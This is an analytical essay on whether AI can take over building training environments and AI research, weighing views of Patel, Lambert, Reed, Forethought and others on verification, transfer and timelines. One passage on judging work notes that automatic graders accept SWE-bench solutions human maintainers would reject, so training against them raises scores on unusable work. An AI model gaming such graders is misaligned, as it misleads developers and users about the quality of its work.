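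For the supply of environments to keep pace with AI research, people's share of the work of building them would have to shrink as research speeds up. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI research to speed up 25-fold once AI matches the best researchers. If AI still built environments 30 times faster than people, people would have to do less than 0.7% of the work. A fixed human share would therefore do little harm early on and much more later, whereas Forethought expects data to slow mainly the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

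The share of the work that people do probably won't stay fixed. AI may learn to do some of the checking that people do now, and one human decision can serve many tasks. If an insurance expert spends eight hours writing rules that apply to 20 tasks, each task takes 24 minutes of the expert's time. Companies will keep people on the parts where people have the biggest advantage, even if AI could do them, badly and with a lot of extra checking. The share of the work that people do therefore overstates the share that only people can do.

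The human part could also grow, because each check may take longer as tasks approach the limit of what experts can judge. If the human part of the 40-hour task rose from 8 hours to 16 and AI's part stayed the same, the speed-up would fall to 2.3.

### Whether research skill can be trained in a data centre

Patel thinks AI is well suited to AI research because so much of the research has measurable results. In pretraining, for example, researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He compares this with mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had objected that there was little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or found new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either, and that working through thousands of well-defined ideas is worth more in machine learning than in mathematics, where the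 main goal is understanding.

Lambert doubts that good measurements are enough. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, April 2025), he reports that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved his team's model at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. Users also don't always find a higher-scoring model more productive.

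Patel suggests broader measures, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, but these can stop tracking general ability once models do well on them. The best models have already mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, yet Patel says GPT-6 still can't be his video editor.

In a reply to Lambert's 2025 essay, a reader proposed training AI on research itself, by testing whether its ideas improve small models. This would avoid much of the need for human graders but use a lot of compute. If one test took 100 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, grading 16 attempts at a task would cost $3,200, and grading 10,000 such tasks would cost $32 million. The shortage of verifiers would partly become a shortage of compute. Ideas that help a small model might also fail in a large one.

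Progress inside the laboratories supports Patel's narrower claim that AI can do much of the research. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work has grown fast, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such skills need many years of new data, though people still supervised that work.

### Skills that need contact with the world

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues separately that even after AI has automated AI research, it would lack examples of how most work is done. He thinks the internet holds descriptions of this work and advice about it, but no record of the steps. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, referring to a round of startup funding. Learning more from each example would not make up for the missing records.

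He also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because what customers want from a new product depends on choices they haven't made yet. Even a very intelligent simulator would lack that data until the product went on sale. Transformer reports a related objection, that current models can't produce realistic practice for messy situations until they understand those situations, and can't understand them without that practice.

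Forethought answers that a learning method can transfer even when a trained model does not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero worked for both games. The Transformer was developed for language but also works for images and sound. A company could therefore develop a method that learns quickly on code and mathematics, test it on games and accounting software, and keep the versions that transferred best. Reed replies that picking the best general method requires a varied set of real problems to test it on.

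The disagreement is partly about how much real data AI needs. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's cars needed far more. If AI learned as efficiently as the teenager, Reed's delay could shrink to the months it takes to get access and collect recordings. But his point about customers would still hold, because even a faster learner has to wait for the result of a product launch.

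Reed's argument is weaker against an intelligence explosion limited to AI research, because there the company is its own customer. He makes an exception for coding for this reason. It is quite possible that AI research will speed up a great deal while management, diplomacy and weapons design improve only as fast as companies can try their models in those fields.

### Judging work better than one's own

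To go beyond human data, AI has to recognise when an answer is better than its usual ones. This is easy where checking takes little effort, as with proofs a computer can verify.

Reed warns that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept, so scores can rise on work that nobody would use. A company that had its AI improve against such graders could see excellent results in training but disappointing ones in real use. Lambert wrote in 2025 that language models were "not much better than humans" at judging between responses. Today's models are far stronger, but a judge only as good as human experts would still be a poor guide to work that surpasses theirs.

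The two sides could therefore each be right about different fields. In mathematics and much of programming, AI can already check solutions that it rarely manages to produce. In business strategy, checking a decision may require a year of sales, and neither AI nor people can speed that up much.

### What each side expects by late 2028

Jack Clark, now at Anthropic and one of the more optimistic forecasters, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish "within a year or two", at least for models smaller than the best. Patel, another optimist, thinks AI as good as the best human researchers is at most a couple of years away and possibly only months.

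In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large computing clusters within a few years, but not "dramatically different in nature". In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he accepts that designing and testing experiments may soon be ten times as fast, while forming hypotheses and building intuition improve much less. He also summarises a podcast discussion in which the AI researcher John Schulman expected AI to make researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill, another guest, expected this to take five to ten years because researchers would still have to absorb results and decide what to try next.

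Neither side has published a full forecast for environments, but their arguments imply different results:

| | If AI can take over the work on data | If people and real-world contact remain necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Building environments | Human hours per good task fall sharply in most fields | Hours fall in software but stay high in law, management and research |
| AI research | AI increasingly chooses research directions as well as running experiments | AI runs experiments much faster, but people still choose the directions |
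| Other work | Models learn unfamiliar jobs from few examples | Models improve in one field at a time, after companies deploy them there |

Lambert also expects AI research to speed up, so faster research alone would not settle the dispute. A clearer sign would be if AI invented a method that replaced a major part of current training, and a model then used that method expertly before people had written much about it. That would show AI overcoming what Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Lambert says he would also expect a less predictable course after a foundational breakthrough that took imagination.
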